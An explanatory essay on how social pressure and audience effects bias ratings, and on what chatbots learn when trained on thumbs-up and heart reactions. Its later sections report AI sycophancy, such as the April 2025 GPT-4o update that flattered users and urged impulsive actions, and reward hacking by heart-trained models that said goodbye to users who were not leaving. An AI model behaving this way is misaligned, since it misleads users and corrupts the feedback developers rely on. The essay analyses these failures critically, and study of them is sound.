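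The main comparison is too imprecise to support the conclusion by Chuai and colleagues that this effect is truly null. They treat any effect within 1% of zero as too small to matter, but the interval extends well past 1%, ruling out a rise of 10% but not one of 3%. The interval for reposts is narrower, but likes and reposts had already diverged by more than 4% in two of the weeks before the change, so that comparison is less reliable than its interval suggests.

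The researchers also asked 203 American users of X to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to like posts on various topics. For abortion, the average rating was 35.5 if likes were public and 40.3 if they were private. Ratings for the other sensitive topics were 3 to 5 points higher when likes were private. Ratings for art and hunger charities barely changed, although the rating for pop culture rose by almost 4 points.

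These increases were statistically significant for every sensitive topic when measured by how much each person's answer changed. Chuai and colleagues play them down because the confidence intervals around the public and private averages overlap, but the change in each person's answer is the better test because the same people answered both questions. The increases were about a tenth of the starting level. If actual likes had risen by that much, the platform data would almost certainly have shown it.

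One explanation the researchers offer is that people act on only some of their intentions, a gap that also appears between what people say they would pay and what they spend. Another is that heavy users and bots give a large share of all likes, which would hide a change among ordinary users. People who wanted to like risky posts discreetly may also have been using second accounts already. Not knowing about the change probably wasn't the main reason, because nearly half the respondents first heard of it from the survey, but those who already knew gave similar answers.

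The null result is hard to interpret for two other reasons. Whoever wrote a post could still see every like, so likes still had an audience, though a smaller one. Opposite responses could also have cancelled out in the total. Someone could now like a politician's post without her colleagues finding out, while a partisan who had been liking posts to show loyalty had less reason to do so. Chuai and colleagues had only the total for each post, so they couldn't tell whether these responses had cancelled out or users hadn't responded at all.

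Random assignment of individuals gives a clearer answer. For an experiment in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) asked students at universities in California to rate their agreement with 15 statements, 10 of them on sensitive topics. Some students knew that other participants would see their answers and names. On the sensitive topics, their answers were different from and less informative than those of students who answered in private. Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, puts the loss of information at 30% to 50%.

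The public answers are less informative in that they predict other facts about the students, including their behavior, less well than the private answers do, according to Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute. Fellow students were also poor at correcting for the distortion, because they didn't realize that it depended mainly on political ideology. A developer who wanted to adjust public ratings for social pressure would similarly need to know which raters distort their answers and in which direction.

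### Two ratings of the same worker

Politeness is easiest to see when the same person judges the same thing twice, once in public and once in private. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019), in *Reputation Inflation*, obtained such data from a large online marketplace for freelance work, where employers rate workers from 1 to 5 stars after each job.

In April 2013 the platform began asking employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again for a similar project, and told them that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not". Over the same period, fewer than 4% gave a public rating of 3 stars or less. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the freelancer 4 stars or more. Almost no employers publicly criticized a freelancer they were privately happy with.

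| Private answer: hire again? | Share of employers | Share of these who publicly gave more than 4.75 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

By these figures, about 81% of all ratings were above 4.75 stars, and roughly 5% of those came from employers who privately leaned against rehiring. Among the lower ratings, the proportion was 57%. A top rating was therefore still informative, since it lowered the chance of private dissatisfaction from 15% to 5%. But a rating even slightly below the top was a far stronger signal, much as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts for a rater with a generous bias.

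The average public rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. Workers might have improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the written comments. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. Over about ten years, the actual average rose by 0.90 stars, but the average predicted from the comments rose by only 0.29. By this estimate, lower standards account for about two-thirds of the increase. The estimate was 57% with a model trained on a later and larger sample. If written praise had also become more generous for the same quality of work, both estimates would be too low.

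Some employers told the platform that they feared retaliation, and others said they didn't want to harm the worker. One in five employers said they had felt pressure to leave a more positive public rating. The platform revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so workers could not retaliate with a bad rating, but they could still complain or refuse to cooperate later.

Filippas and colleagues describe these as *reflected costs*, since part of the harm to the worker comes back to the employer. In their model, an employer who has received bad work gives a good rating anyway if

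$$b \leq c\,\Delta w$$

Here $b$ is what telling the truth is worth to her, $\Delta w$ is the pay the worker would lose from a bad rating, and $c$ is the share of that loss she feels herself, through guilt or the worker's anger.

For example, suppose that half the workers do good work 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and that good work is worth 1. If every employer is honest, workers with a good rating can expect to earn 0.76 on their next job and those with a bad rating 0.57, so $\Delta w$ is 0.19. An employer who feels half of this loss will be honest only if honesty is worth more than 0.095 to her, while one who feels none of it will be honest for any positive $b$.

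The model explains why ratings are too high more easily than why they keep rising. As more employers lie, a good rating becomes less valuable and the penalty for a bad one shrinks. In the example, the penalty falls to 0.13 when nearly everyone lies, which should encourage some employers to be honest again. Ratings probably keep rising because, once most workers have 5 stars, a rating of 4 becomes harmful and considerate employers stop giving it. A model with only two grades leaves this out.

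In March 2015 the platform in effect tested the theory by starting to show the private scores on workers' profiles. It showed them as an average that changed only after five new ratings came in, so workers couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The initial effect was small, but at the rate Filippas and colleagues estimated, the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years.

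The scores were still practically anonymous, so fear of an angry worker can't easily explain the rise. Filippas and colleagues think guilt is more likely, because employers now knew that a low score could make a worker lose work. Average ratings also rose in the other four marketplaces they examined, including a home-sharing site. Ratings of products such as films don't show the same inflation, presumably because raters don't worry about hurting a film.

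### Is criticism more sincere than praise?

The near-absence of false criticism in the freelance data fits a philosophical argument about moral judgments. Licon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Moral Praise and Moral Criticism*, holds that a stranger's moral criticism is more likely to be sincere than a stranger's moral praise, other things being equal. Praise is easy to give, and people have many reasons to give it that are unrelated to merit, as when a dinner guest compliments the food. Criticism can provoke retaliation, so people have a reason to avoid it unless they mean it.

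Third parties can punish praise as well as criticism. In one of Licon's examples, a man in a strongly Democratic area says that Trump supporters are brave, and he loses most of his customers. Licon treats this risk as roughly equal for both, so the overall difference in risk comes from the target, who rarely resents a compliment. He offers this as a rule of thumb for strangers in Western societies, because most of the psychological evidence comes from there.

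As with other costly signals, criticism given despite the risk of retaliation is evidence of sincerity only if that risk deters insincere critics more than sincere ones. This is plausible for employers reviewing a freelancer, since few of them would gain anything from a false complaint, but less plausible for a rival freelancer who poses as a client and would profit from one.

The same reasoning applies to praise that carries a risk. If all of a person's friends despise a politician, a public like for that politician is better evidence of sincerity than a like for a friend's holiday photo, provided the person has no other audience to impress. But if embarrassment keeps most of the politician's admirers silent, the number of likes will understate the number of admirers.

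### Rating a chatbot alone

When someone clicks a thumbs button in a private chat, no friends are watching and no worker's income depends on the click. The pressure to conform that Huang and Lin measured should therefore be mostly absent, and so should the fear of retaliation. The size of the effects on WeChat or in the freelance market can't be used to estimate the size of any bias in chatbot ratings.

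Users could also feel guilty about giving a chatbot a bad rating if they treat it as a person. Filippas and colleagues cite a study of hotels that began replying to bad reviews on a travel site. Fewer guests then left bad reviews, although the hotels had not improved, perhaps because the replies reminded guests that a person would read their complaints. A chatbot replies to every message, often with an apology, which might discourage bad ratings in the same way.

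Most users don't seem to feel they need to be polite to AI, however. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, 81.5% of users were blunt, 5.6% were polite and 0.4% were deferential. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that people reserved softening phrases for other humans, but were more likely to describe themselves as polite toward more advanced AI systems. The way users word a request is only weak evidence of how they rate the answer.

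The developer is also a kind of audience. Users who know that rating a conversation lets the company keep it may not rate good advice about an illness or a divorce, for much the same reason that X's users might have hesitated to like a risky post. If many users do this, ratings will underrepresent sensitive conversations, including ones that went well.

Other AI feedback has a human audience. Colleagues can see an emoji reaction to an AI summary in a shared work channel, and an employee may not want to criticize a tool that her manager chose. The evidence from WeChat and the freelance market is more relevant to this kind of feedback. A developer could measure the pressure by asking a random half of the employees to give their ratings in private and comparing the two groups' scores. Private ratings might still be inflated if employees believed that low scores would get the team behind the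 tool into trouble, since employers in the freelance market raised the scores they gave even when nobody could trace the scores to them.

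## What happens when models are trained on thumbs and hearts

A private rating has no human audience, but developers train later versions of the chatbot on it. This gives the chatbot a role that doesn't exist in classical signaling theory, which has only a sender and a receiver.

The model doesn't give the ratings or bear the burden of giving them, but training shifts it, over many answers, toward the kinds that earn the most approval. This can happen even if every rating is sincere.

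Making ratings take more effort does little about this, since someone who sincerely enjoyed a compliment can make that effort as easily as someone who checked the facts. A model can also add a compliment to any answer, but it needs the relevant knowledge to correct a mistake.

### Quality plus appeal

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) analyze a similar problem among people. Their agents differ in their *natural action*, which is what an agent would do if nobody were judging her, and their *gaming ability*, which is how easily she can push that action higher. As the reward for a higher action grows, an agent's action reveals more about her gaming ability and less about her natural action. One of their applications is web search, where a site may rank highly because it is relevant or because its owner is good at gaming the search engine's rankings.

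A simple version for chatbots is

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + s \times \text{appeal}$$

Appeal here means anything that raises approval without making the answer better, and $s$ is the strength of its effect on ratings. If quality and appeal are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the ratings is $1 + s^2$, and quality explains $1/(1+s^2)$ of it. The table also shows the gains when a developer generates four answers and keeps the highest-rated one. These gains are in standard deviations and assume that both traits follow a bell curve.

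| $s$ | Variation in ratings that quality explains | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Quality rises in every row, so even ratings that mostly reflect appeal can improve a model. The danger is greater when more appealing answers tend to be worse, as when the answer people want to hear is wrong. If $s$ is 2 and appeal and quality have a correlation of −0.6, keeping the top-rated answer lowers quality by about 0.13.

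Stronger incentives don't always make a measure less informative. *Stakes and Signals* examines a Brazilian test that similar students took either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes university entrance exam. Higher stakes widened the gap between rich and poor students, which suggests that wealthier families paid for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at college. Perhaps the ability to prepare for a test also helps at university. Similarly, a model might win approval by explaining things more clearly. Finding out what models learn from approval therefore takes evidence, and Meta has published some of the best.

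### A chatbot trained on hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to get more of them.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with *retention*, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after her first day. When a user's first-day heart ratio was 10 percentage points higher, her odds of retention were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day, but it can't show that hearts make people stay, because someone who already likes the chatbot will probably give more hearts and also come back.

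The researchers then built a reward model from a million conversations, a tenth of which had received a heart, to estimate the probability that a response will get one. They used it to train three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. They tested each version on live users with at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
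|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness / safety / hearts | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to about 1,100 with one version and 1,280 with the other. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the test assigned users to versions and one user may send many prompts. The larger gain is much more certain, with an interval of about 19% to 37%.

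Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages don't mean much because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means the helpfulness reward model gives the baseline's response about a 56% chance of being preferred to the aggressive version's. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point on prompts written to provoke them, and weighting hearts more heavily did not raise them further.

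The researchers think the moderate version strikes a healthy balance. It gained about a third as many extra hearts as the aggressive version and lost a little over a quarter as much helpfulness, so its trade-off was only slightly better. Its increase in "bye" was more than half as large as the aggressive version's.

The farewells came from the training data. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model scored farewells highly, and the aggressive version began to produce them when nobody was leaving. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye, then repeated it on every following turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is *reward hacking*, in which training raises the measured reward without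 delivering what the reward was meant to measure.

Farewells can't explain much of the 28% gain in hearts, though. The share of messages with a "bye" rose by about two percentage points, and if those messages kept drawing hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the change in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

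The change in tone is harder to judge. A warmer chatbot may be better for someone who wants company. But the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style. The live test counted hearts but did not measure retention, so it can't show whether more people came back when hearts increased. The original correlation between hearts and retention may not hold here, because it came from models that had not been trained to attract hearts.

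As one remedy, the researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. They had added the two scores together, which lets a high predicted-hearts score make up for a low helpfulness score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

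The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

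A new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody reduces the old one's weight. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but adding 0.3 for hearts cut helpfulness's share of the total from 70% to 54%. OpenAI has not said what weights it used, or how sycophantic the update would have been without the thumbs signal. Its account makes thumbs a plausible contributor but doesn't establish them as the main cause. OpenAI's shorter statement from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more generally to too much focus on short-term feedback.

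Before launch, the new version did well on standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company gave the quantitative results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

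OpenAI acknowledges that this was, in hindsight, a mistake. The A/B test relied on the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to win, so it was a poor check on that training. The testers' reactions were more independent. Even so, experts presumably have vague misgivings about many models that turn out fine, and a company that acted on every misgiving would release very little.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on trials more influence, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs, which it still described as often useful. In its earlier statement, the company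 said it was changing how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Do people rate agreement more highly?

OpenAI's explanation depends on people giving better ratings to answers that agree with them. The thumbs-up data from Claude also supports this assumption, but experiments with random assignment give stronger evidence.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two such experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read an AI response that either supported the poster or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat their actions as reasonable and justified for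 half of them, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the rest.

People who got the supportive response rated its quality 9% higher in both experiments. They also trusted the AI more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. After the live chats, they were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to do things like apologize.

A 9% difference is about half a point on the seven-point scale. If we drew one rating at random from each group in the live chats, the supportive chatbot's rating would be higher about 59% of the time, judging by the spread of scores that the published confidence interval implies. If raters choosing between two responses split the same way, a reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula would score the supportive response about 0.37 higher, close to the fluent wrong answer's lead in the earlier example. The bias in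 each rating is modest, but training could apply it to every conversation about a personal dispute.

The live experiment doesn't show that people prefer flattery to a balanced answer, because the alternative was a chatbot that had to find fault with them. Many of the conflicts were ambiguous, and some participants may have rated that chatbot lower because it was unfair. The Reddit experiment is better in this respect, since the critical response at least matched the forum's verdict. Both experiments also measured whether people intended to use the AI again, and intentions can differ from behavior.

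Participants apparently didn't notice the bias. They rated the supportive and critical responses as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026), and in the earlier experiments they were as likely to call the supportive chatbot fair or objective as the critical one. Their approval was probably sincere, but in the live chats it was uninformed. The chatbot had instructions to take their side whatever they told it, so its support was no evidence that they were right. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might like such a chatbot less if they could see what it was doing. If so, the approval would fail the reflective test too.

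Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people when they published the work in *Science* under the same title. Some participants believed that a person had written the response. This belief made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on special faith in AI.

The same research compared 11 AI models with human advice-givers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and they sided with the poster in 51% of the disputes where the Reddit forum had not. Training on approval could produce this pattern, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause. The human answers came largely from newspaper-style columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than the advice most people get from friends.

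### When the predicted winner lost

Sometimes a model trained on approval doesn't even become more popular. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta built for chatting with user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's aim was engagement, which has its own problems as a goal. It measured how regularly people used the characters (*breadth*) and how much use came from those who used them at all (*depth*). Meta ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version.

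Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch did better than the one they were tested against. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%.

The reward model trained on user traffic had rated version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually good result compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But a second reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, rated version 12's responses higher only 43.7% of the time. The live test was more consistent with the second model's ratings.

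Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A reward model is most reliable for responses similar to those it was trained on. As the chat model is trained to score higher, its responses can become unlike most of that training data, and the reward model's scores for them are then mostly guesswork. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most other versions, which the researchers came to see as inauthentic.

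They now try to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, ideally near 60%, and treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. The next three versions followed these rules, and engagement rose again. But the threshold is based largely on one failure out of eight, so it may not suit other products or even later versions of this one.

Version 12 wasn't a clean test of training on thumbs, because most of the reward in this project comes from trained annotators who compare pairs of responses. Models that predict users' reactions, including thumbs and hearts, are secondary. But the researchers cite version 12's failure as one reason they no longer use those predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. The other reason is that they found biases in the reactions themselves.

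| What users do | What training may pick up |
|---|---|
| Ignore a clarifying question and rate the final answer | Long answers that guess what the user meant |
| Give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, amid thanks and good-nights | Flattery and farewells |
| Give different proportions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down in different activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation | A reward model that recognizes the activity and ignores how good the response is |
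| Show their mood in earlier messages | A reward model that scores the mood and overlooks the latest response |

The second of these biases led Meta's other chatbot to learn to say goodbye. All of them can arise even when users are sincere, because when and where users leave a rating depends on more than the quality of the response they are rating.

Meta now uses the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation to help choose training examples. A model writes several responses to a prompt, and the highest-scoring one goes into the training set if it is good enough. This is gentler than using the predictions as rewards, since it can only pick from responses that a model already produces, but it isn't safe in itself. The heart experiment also picked the best of four responses, repeating the process for about 10,000 steps, and the farewells still appeared. The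 amount of optimization pressure probably matters more than the method.

Correcting the reward model may not be enough either. In one test, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A developer who saw only the final model might have wrongly blamed users' taste for emojis.

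### How much weight should ratings get?

These ratings are worth using despite their biases. Paid annotators follow the developer's guidelines, and their priorities may differ from those of the product's users. Users know what they were trying to do. They also produce enormous numbers of ratings while using the chatbot, even if only one message in a thousand gets a heart.

The ratings can also predict behavior. Han and colleagues used the heart reward model to score responses from ten earlier versions of their chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live tests. A developer could use such scores to reject a version that users would like less, without exposing anyone to it. In Meta's character project, predictions of thumbs-up also largely matched annotators' judgments of which versions were better.

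It also matters little that users rate one response at a time. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired comparisons and kept only one response from each pair, labeled good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at predicting the original preferences than one trained on the pairs.

The correlation of 0.95 is for hearts, not helpfulness, and it comes from models that Meta had not trained directly to earn hearts. When the researchers did train models to earn hearts, the reward model still predicted correctly which version would get more, but the heart-trained versions were less helpful. Version 12 failed differently, because the reward model was wrong about what users would respond to. A live A/B test can catch an error like that, but it would have counted the heart-trained models as successes unless the developer also measured something besides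 hearts.

One response is to give ratings less weight than they seem to deserve. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why this can make decisions more accurate. In their model a decision-maker multiplies the observed data by a weight $\beta$, and people manipulate the data more when the weight is higher. For ratings, this means replacing $s$ in the earlier formula with $\beta$, so that appeal has more effect on ratings as the developer relies on them more. With quality and appeal again independent and equally variable, the average squared error in judging quality is

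$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the information about quality that the developer loses by discounting the ratings, and the second is the appeal that remains. The developer can correct for the average level of appeal, so only differences in appeal cause errors. Ignoring the ratings gives an error of 1. Taking them at face value, with a weight of 1, gives the same error because the ratings contain as much appeal as quality.

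A more careful developer would keep collecting new data and refitting the weight. She would eventually settle at about 0.68, where the weight is the best fit to the latest data and the error is 0.32. Lowering the weight to 0.59 would reduce the error to 0.29. Starting from 0.68, a slightly lower weight loses very little information, and it makes the ratings more informative by reducing manipulation.

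A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to because it makes the ratings cleaner, and an analyst who studied those cleaner ratings would recommend raising the weight to 0.74. A developer who followed that advice would bring the manipulation back. Something similar could happen to a team that relied less on thumbs after a sycophantic release, found a year later that thumbs tracked quality rather well, and decided to rely on them more again.

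These particular weights come from convenient assumptions, so a developer can't use them to set the weight for a chatbot. Frankel and Kartik also assume that the decision-maker cares only about their model's equivalent of quality. If warmth is part of what users rightly want, ratings deserve more weight than the model gives them.

Competition makes restraint harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a market with many lenders, a bank that underuses credit data loses out to its rivals, because borrowers don't change their behavior in response to one bank. A chatbot developer has more control, since the weight it gives to user feedback directly affects how its own model changes. But it has to be willing to release a model that gets fewer hearts than it could have.

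## Time spent as a sign of approval

A user who spends half an hour with a chatbot could have spent it on something else, so her time looks like better evidence of approval than a click that takes a second. Companies also have far more data on time spent than on ratings, because every session has a length even if the user rates nothing. Many companies also earn money from the time users spend. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a video platform with over 400 million daily users that makes total engagement its central business metric because its income depends on people staying in the app.

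Time spent could in principle pass Spence's test, since someone who dislikes the chatbot gets nothing from an hour with it and should leave. This argument assumes that people consider whether the hour is worthwhile before they spend it, and that they stay only because they like what they get, but either assumption can be wrong.

### Sen's objection to reading preference from choice

Economists call the preferences they infer from choices *revealed preferences*. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938 so that economists could study demand without measuring anyone's satisfaction. It requires choices to be consistent. If someone picks an apple when she could have had nothing, she shouldn't pick nothing on another occasion when the apple is available.

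The economist Amartya Sen found a simple counterexample, retold in Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*. A guest leaves the last apple on the table because she doesn't want to look greedy. If there had been several apples, she would have taken one. Her choices break the rule, but she isn't confused and her taste for apples hasn't changed. Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims or values.

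Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) had already objected more broadly that economists gave each person a single ranking of the options and expected it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarize what she thought should be done and describe what she actually did. One reason to doubt that a single ranking can do all this is what Sen called *commitment*, which is acting on a value for its own sake, even when doing so lowers one's own welfare. A volunteer might spend every evening correcting a chatbot's mistakes in an endangered language and find both the work and the chatbot tedious, yet her usage log would look like that of a devoted user.

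This objection applies when a developer treats minutes as a measure of how much people benefit. A developer who only wants to forecast usage doesn't need to know why people stay. Sen's guest and the volunteer both chose deliberately, so a developer who knew their reasons could still interpret their choices correctly. The problem is harder when people didn't really choose.

### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking about it. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she actually hopes he will move it out of reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

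In their model, a user views items such as posts or videos one after another. Her deliberate self gets an average value $v$ from each item as long as it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. Each item also costs her $W$, the value of what she could be doing instead. But with probability $p$, an item appeals to her impulsive self, and she then moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's *moreishness*. If she visits at all, the expected length of her session, $T$, and her expected benefit, $S$, are

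$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first part of each formula covers the items she wants, and the second covers the items she views after she has had enough. For example, let $v$ be 2 and $W$ be 1, so that she gains 1 from every item she wants and loses 1 on every item she doesn't.

| Content | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Benefit to her |
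|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same session length, so a company that measures only session length can't tell them apart, although the user is far better off in one than in the other. If the company can change only the moreishness, sessions will be longest at the point where the user gains nothing. A little beyond that point, her deliberate self expects a loss from visiting, and she stops altogether. This would explain why someone might use an app more and more and then suddenly delete her account.

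Moreish content isn't always bad, since people may also enjoy it more on reflection. In that case, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement is nearly the best thing a company can do for its users.

Engagement can mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse. A series of long instructional videos may hold people longer than one short video that teaches the same thing. A chatbot could take ten exchanges to settle something it could have settled in two. Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, show that this can happen even to a fully rational person. In their example, someone waits for useful information from a source that benefits from holding her attention. The source can make its messages rarer but more conclusive,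 so that waiting is still only just worthwhile. She stays longer and ends up barely better off than if she had left at once.

Kleinberg and colleagues take the deliberate self's preferences to be the person's real ones. This is a value judgment, and it could be wrong in particular cases. Someone who meant to chat for ten minutes and stayed for an hour may be glad she did. The model also doesn't measure how moreish any real product is, so it gives a developer a reason to doubt session length but no way to tell how much to doubt it.

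### Steering an algorithm that wants your time

A user who knows she is easily tempted might try to train the algorithm by ignoring content she would rather not see. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models when this would be worthwhile for her. One example is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Each round of the model has four steps.

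1. The algorithm recommends whichever type of music it expects to bring the most listening time, given what it has inferred about her so far.
2. Her deliberate self decides whether to play it.
3. If she plays it, her impulsive self determines how long she listens.
4. The algorithm uses her decision to play or refuse to update its estimate of what kind of listener she is.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 8, but the singer holds her attention twice as long. Most other listeners like the singer best, so the algorithm starts there. If she accepts, she gets 8 in this round and in every later one, because nothing distinguishes her from the singer's other fans. If she refuses, she gets nothing in this round, but the algorithm learns what she wants and she gets 10 from then on. Refusing therefore costs her 8 now and gains her 2 in each later round. It takes four later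 rounds to make up the loss, or five rounds in total:

$$\frac{10}{10-8} = 5$$

She will refuse only if she looks more than five steps ahead. Shirali measures foresight by how steeply a person discounts the future. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, her horizon is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 steps, and refusing is worth 90 to her in total, compared with 80 for accepting. At 75%, her horizon is 4 steps, and refusing is worth 30, compared with 32 for accepting. A listener with a horizon shorter than five steps will keep playing the singer's songs, and her listening record will look like an enthusiastic fan's.

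Small regrets are the hardest to communicate. If the singer were worth 9.5 instead of 8, the listener would have to look 20 steps ahead, because she would gain only half a point in each later round.

Now suppose the service adds a "not interested" button, and pressing it costs her 1 in effort. The button tells the algorithm what kind of listener she is, so she no longer has to refuse the singer every time. She does have to refuse at least half the time. The singer's songs hold her twice as long, so if she accepted them more often than that, recommending them would still bring more listening time than calm music. At that limit the first round is worth $8 \times 0.5 - 1 = 3$ to her, which is 5 less than if she had simply accepted. At 2 per round, she makes up the difference in two and a half later rounds, so the horizon she needs is

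$$\frac{10-(8\times 0.5-1)}{10-8} = 3.5$$

Each extra point the button deducts adds half a step to the horizon she needs. She needs a horizon of 3 if the button deducts nothing and 4 if it deducts 2 points. If it deducts 4 points, she needs 5, the same as without the button, so it no longer helps.

So the button helps because it lets the listener say what she wants without giving up as much of what she is offered. Shirali describes it as a costly signal, but the cost isn't what makes it useful, and it isn't needed to keep people honest either. Shirali assumes that nobody presses the button on the content they like best, which seems reasonable, since a fan who did so would hear less of her favorite singer. This is close to the cheap-talk case in which sender and receiver want the same thing. A developer who followed the model would make such a button as easy to use as possible.

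Shirali's result is theoretical and untested on data. He assumes that there are only two kinds of content, that users know how much each is worth to them, that their interests stay fixed during a session, that the deliberate self has full control over whether to start, and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The horizons of 5 and 3.5 apply only when other users' tastes outweigh a given user's. If enough people share her tastes, she can steer the algorithm without looking so far ahead.

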